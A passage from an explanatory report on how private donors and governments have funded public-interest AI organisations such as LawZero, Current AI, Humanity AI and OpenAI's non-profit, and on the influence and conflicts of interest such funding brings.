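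A smaller gift from Turner may be a better model for initial philanthropic funding. In December 2000, other countries agreed to reduce the American share of the UN's regular budget from 25% to 22%. Congress had made this a condition of paying much of the US debt to the UN. Many of the other countries had already set their 2001 budgets and could not start paying more until 2002, so Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap. He knew how much the UN needed and for how long, and governments had already agreed to cover the amount after that.

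Turner's original $1 billion paid for many useful projects, and the foundation still raises money for the UN, but the gift did not make the UN less dependent on the United States, its largest contributor. American arrears to the UN are now more than four times Turner's pledge.

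## What has private money built so far, and what influence does it buy?

Buffett and Turner gave money to existing international bodies. Donors who want AI to serve the public have mostly had to build new organisations, and they have often paid much less than they announced.

| Organisation | Promised or sought | Received or handed out | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | About $30 million from donors | A research team, and a safer kind of AI still in development |
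| Current AI | More than $400 million committed; a target of $2.5 billion | It had just started spending in July 2026 | Early work on free, public AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $8 million from its shared fund, besides its members' own grants | Grants to American organisations |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | $1.5 million sought over three years | $70,000, then an award of $45,000 | A long memo, a lobbying tour and a round table |
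| OpenAI's original non-profit | $1 billion pledged | About $130 million in gifts | Published research, including the first GPT model |

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit lab in Montreal, in June 2025. It aims to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it to monitor AI agents and stop dangerous actions. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) reported that he had about 15 staff and $30 million, and that he expected the money to fund the basic research for about 18 months. The first donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

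In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Bengio estimated that its donors' money would have lasted until about December. At recent exchange rates, the full C$300 million would pay for roughly one year of the 300-researcher safety lab costed earlier, but the governments could pay less.

LawZero is the best example so far of donors starting an AI project that governments then agree to support. The donors paid for a team and a research plan that two governments found convincing, but nobody can yet say whether the method works. In its September announcement, LawZero (2026) still described Scientist AI as under development.

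The new money also changes who can influence the lab. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Two governments are now its largest backers, and their ministers praised the project for strengthening national control over AI. LawZero will build its computing infrastructure in Canada and open an office in Berlin. Those may be good decisions for other reasons, but they are also what one would expect if the funders wanted domestic benefits in return. LawZero's independent board gives it some protection, as long as the board could afford to refuse a funder's request.

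### Current AI and Humanity AI

Current AI began at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It aims to provide a "public option", AI that anyone can use free of charge, including people whose languages commercial models handle badly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that the French government put in the first €100 million. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also contributed. By July 2026, commitments had passed $400 million, about a sixth of what Current AI hopes to raise over five years, and it had only just started spending.

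Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so they don't expect a profit. This removes the pressure to earn a return, but not other pressures. DeepMind has little reason to object to a model for languages it makes no money from, but it might be less generous if Current AI built something that competed with its main products. That is unlikely for now, because even if Current AI reached its target, it would have about $500 million a year, roughly a twentieth of the annual cost of the frontier lab that Juijn and colleagues designed.

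Ten American foundations announced Humanity AI in October 2025 to give ordinary people more say over AI, mainly by funding research, journalism and campaign groups. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* explains that the members make some grants individually and others from a shared fund. The shared fund awarded its first $8 million in May 2026, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten groups, including the AI Now Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, received $500,000 each. The other $3 million went to a project that will host discussions in libraries about how communities use AI.

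Humanity AI (2026) opened another $10 million to applicants in September. The two rounds together make up less than 4% of the $500 million, although the members' own grants also count towards the total. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* mentions "aligned grantmaking" across the partners' existing portfolios. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the $500 million the foundations would have given anyway.

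None of Humanity AI's published grants pays for an international agency or a lab, and its open call accepts only American non-profits. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told Fast Company that even if his foundation spent all of its $9 billion on AI, it would not come close to the industry's investment. The coalition has sensibly chosen work in which the industry's greater spending matters less.

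### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Guerreschi's coalition has had far less success with donors. Its first appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, raised nothing. Its later page lists $70,000, of which $60,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, who recommends grants on the site. The fund awarded another $45,000 around the middle of 2026, which the page's total doesn't include. Including that award, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supplied about nine-tenths of the money.

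The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI did a lot with little money. Volunteers contributed about 2,000 hours, and the coalition estimates that its American tour cost about $180 per high-value meeting. But no government has adopted the plan. Guerreschi complained that he spent far too much of his time on fundraising and administration, and in 2026 he considered handing the project to a larger organisation that would employ its staff. The lab the coalition originally proposed now looks even more remote, since it wanted $15 billion to start with and has raised less than $150,000.

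### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI is the main test of whether gifts can pay for a frontier lab, because its founders set out to build one as a charity. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Amazon Web Services and others pledged $1 billion to the new non-profit. The next year it applied to the American tax authorities for charitable status. According to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, OpenAI said in the application that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with businesses, and that it would make its research freely available. Its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman.

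OpenAI's founders did not expect to need the $1 billion quickly, and most of it never arrived. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, including less than $45 million from Musk. This was enough to hire excellent researchers and train the first GPT model, which OpenAI published in 2018. The non-profit's expenses that year were $51 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

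By then OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute. By OpenAI's account, published during a legal dispute with Musk, its most prominent donor, he wanted a majority stake in any for-profit company and control of its board. He withheld money during the negotiations, and Hoffman had to cover salaries. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Whatever his motives, OpenAI was in a weak position to argue with him because it had salaries to pay every month and he could stop giving at any time.

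Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, bought influence more openly with a smaller gift. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board, where he could question managers and vote on major decisions. That seems a reasonable condition for almost a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever received. Even so, OpenAI did not remain dependent on donations.

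In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times the total donors had given. The non-profit's expenses fell to $3.3 million for the year as work moved to the subsidiary.

If donors had given OpenAI the full $1 billion, it could have stayed a charity for longer, perhaps by several years. But to keep it at the frontier, they would have had to keep increasing their gifts as costs rose. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, has remained a non-profit. It publishes open models but does not try to match the spending of the leading companies. Gifts can support a lab with these more modest aims for many years.

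OpenAI could also turn to commercial investors, who could see that its models would sell. A safety lab might lack that option. LawZero also reached the point where donations would no longer cover its plans, and it turned to governments. A founder who wants a lab to remain in public hands should talk to governments before donations run out, because commercial investors may be able to decide faster.

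### Does OpenAI's non-profit still control the company?

The 2019 structure formally gave the non-profit complete control of OpenAI and gave investors none. The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

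Microsoft had no seat on that board. Selling only non-voting shares in a public lab would likewise not remove investors' influence, because they could still offer the staff new jobs, refuse to invest again or withhold computers. Employees who own shares may also side with investors, because they too would lose money if the company collapsed.

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee at the foundation can require the company to halt the release of a model. But the foundation and the company started with almost identical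 boards, so the committee may struggle to act independently of the company.

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Its latest tax filing, which the New York Times obtained, values its holdings at $167 billion at the end of that year, more than the assets of any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

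The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little relative to its assets. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that most of the 2025 money went to 208 community groups. Nearly 3,000 had applied, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year, in addition to an earlier $25 billion pledge with no deadline. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars.

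American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but if the rule applied to it, it would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year, and it would need to sell or borrow against shares to do so. Just 0.25% of its holdings would pay for the €375 million safety agency for a year.

The original donors thus helped create a charity with more than 1,000 times what they gave. That is a great success if they wanted money for good causes, but if they wanted a frontier lab that felt no need to generate a financial return, as OpenAI described itself in 2016, they lost it within four years. Musk sued on roughly those grounds, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the non-profit's mission. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the mission has stayed the same and that useful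 products are the best way to carry it out.

### What the Gates Foundation gets from the WHO

Donors can influence an established international body such as the World Health Organization, which depends mostly on voluntary contributions. The Gates Foundation gave it about $830 million in 2022–23, more than any government except those of the United States and Germany.

The foundation has no vote in the World Health Assembly, where member states set the WHO's priorities, but it can influence the organisation's work by choosing which of those priorities to fund. Much of its money has gone to eradicating polio. In 2016–17 the polio programme accounted for about a fifth of the WHO's budget, while work on heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which kill far more people, attracted little voluntary money.

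The foundation's choice was defensible, since cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99% since 1988 and member states themselves had voted for eradication. The difficulty comes when money for one goal also pays for other work. In some countries, staff on the polio programme also watched for measles and other outbreaks, so the WHO had to look for new money to keep them as the programme shrank.

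Donors can also affect what experts are willing to say. In 2007 Arata Kochi, then head of the WHO's malaria programme, complained in an internal memo that so many leading malaria scientists depended on Gates Foundation money that independent review of research was becoming difficult. This was one official's judgement, and he had his own disputes with the foundation. But an AI agency would be more exposed to this problem, because very few people can test frontier models, and a small group of donors already funds many of those who work outside companies and governments.

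The WHO is trying to rely less on donors by raising its members' dues. In 2022 members agreed to increase dues in stages until, by 2030–31, they equal half of the WHO's 2022–23 core budget. The increases depend on governments that have other demands on their money, and the United States, the largest payer, has left. A new AI agency would find it easier to start with adequate dues than to replace donors later, once members are used to someone else paying.

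### When a few donors supply most of the money

Giving to AI safety is even more concentrated than giving to the WHO. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving provided about $400 million in 2025, more than 70% of the total for the funders it lists. Most of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion in 2026 and that the OpenAI Foundation will enter the field with perhaps $250 million. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because funders give to one another.

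A dominant funder shapes a field even if it never interferes with a grantee. Researchers know which topics it likes, and young people choose careers accordingly. If it loses interest in a topic or makes a mistake, few others can fill the gap.

One remedy is to pool the money, so that a grantee answers to a committee instead of a single rich person. Humanity AI does this with part of its budget, through a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. Pooling helps less when the same donors finance several funds. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group. LawZero has received money from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Each organisation has several funders, but because they share some of them, a researcher who quarrels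 with one funder could face the same problem at the next employer.

A cap on each donor's share is a stronger rule but harder to satisfy. Suppose the €375 million agency accepted no more than 10% of its budget, or €37.5 million, from any one donor. Even if every funder in the bulletin gave as much as the cap allowed, and the smaller ones gave the agency their entire AI safety budgets, it would receive less than €250 million at their expected 2026 level of giving, and states would need to pay the rest. The same cap would have cost Guerreschi's coalition, a very small organisation, almost all of its income. It makes sense to phase in a cap as a body grows, with the schedule written into its founding rules.

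### Donors who are rich because of AI

Many of these donors own or have owned stakes in the companies an agency would oversee. Tallinn invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could make them among the world's largest donors once the company goes public. Nvidia backs LawZero.

Donors' financial interests could conflict with an agency's findings. If the agency reported a serious flaw in an OpenAI model and the company's value fell by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than four times the agency's annual budget. The foundation might support the agency anyway, since preventing harm from AI is part of its mission, but the agency's director would know how much the report had cost the donor.

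Donors can reduce their conflict of interest by selling their shares and giving cash, ideally several years' worth at once. That also protects the recipient from a fall in AI share prices. However, founders who sell may lose influence over their companies, which could then become less careful. Some donors will also prefer to wait, hoping the shares will rise. A donor who keeps the shares should at least have no say over whom the agency investigates.

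Critics argue more broadly that AI safety work as a whole serves its funders. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices, and some of the critics it quoted feared that strict licensing would protect the largest developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". People concerned about bias, jobs or surveillance argue that donors' interest in future catastrophes draws attention away from harms companies are causing now.

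This charge is partly right, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies and donors influence which dangers get studied. But it fits some of the donors' positions badly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes Tallinn's priorities as including speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Anthropic would be subject to all of these, and a speed limit could cost its shareholders a lot of money. An argument for regulation also doesn't become false because its supporters might profit. A better test is to ask who would gain from each rule, and to do that, outsiders need to know who paid for the advice.

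Epoch AI learned the value of disclosing its funding from its work with OpenAI. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions. Epoch did not reveal this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive score on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known whom they were working for, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, and shows that Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million since 2022.

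Publishing a list of donors does not make Epoch less reliant on Coefficient, and readers still have to judge whether the money affected the research. Disclosure may also discourage some donors. In 2025, while fighting Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, demanding information about their funding. A safety agency could reasonably require the names of all large donors, but it should expect a few to decide not to give.

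### Which work can donors start, and who keeps it going?

Private money has done best with expert work that needs neither a huge data centre nor legal authority. METR runs largely on donations, and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack provided much of what the public knows about it. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which collects gifts from many philanthropists. That is less than 5% of the estimated annual cost of a full safety agency, and it helped pay for the kind of investigation such an agency would carry out. Donors have also funded years of data collection at Epoch and the first stage of research at LawZero.

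Private donors have not sustained a lab at the frontier. Donors funded OpenAI at the start, and investors took over when its costs grew. Donors also have not created any body with a right to inspect labs. METR could study the attack because OpenAI let it, and a larger donation would not have given METR the power to demand access. Only governments can grant that power, so the handover from donors to states is the most important part of any plan for an agency.

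A fixed end date, like the three years that Harris and Deb propose, stops donors from running a public institution indefinitely and gives governments a reason to decide whether to take over. It can also destroy a useful organisation, because good staff start looking for other jobs long before the money runs out, and a government that wants better terms can wait until the last month to negotiate. A donor could reduce this risk by holding back enough money for an extra year, to be released only if states had already signed an agreement to take over.

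LawZero's experience suggests that governments will take over a research project when they see a benefit at home. An inspectorate would offer them fewer jobs and no national AI system, so its founders could not count on the same enthusiasm. The founders would need commitments from states before hiring inspectors, whereas a testing group or a small safety lab could reasonably start with donors' money and seek public funding later.
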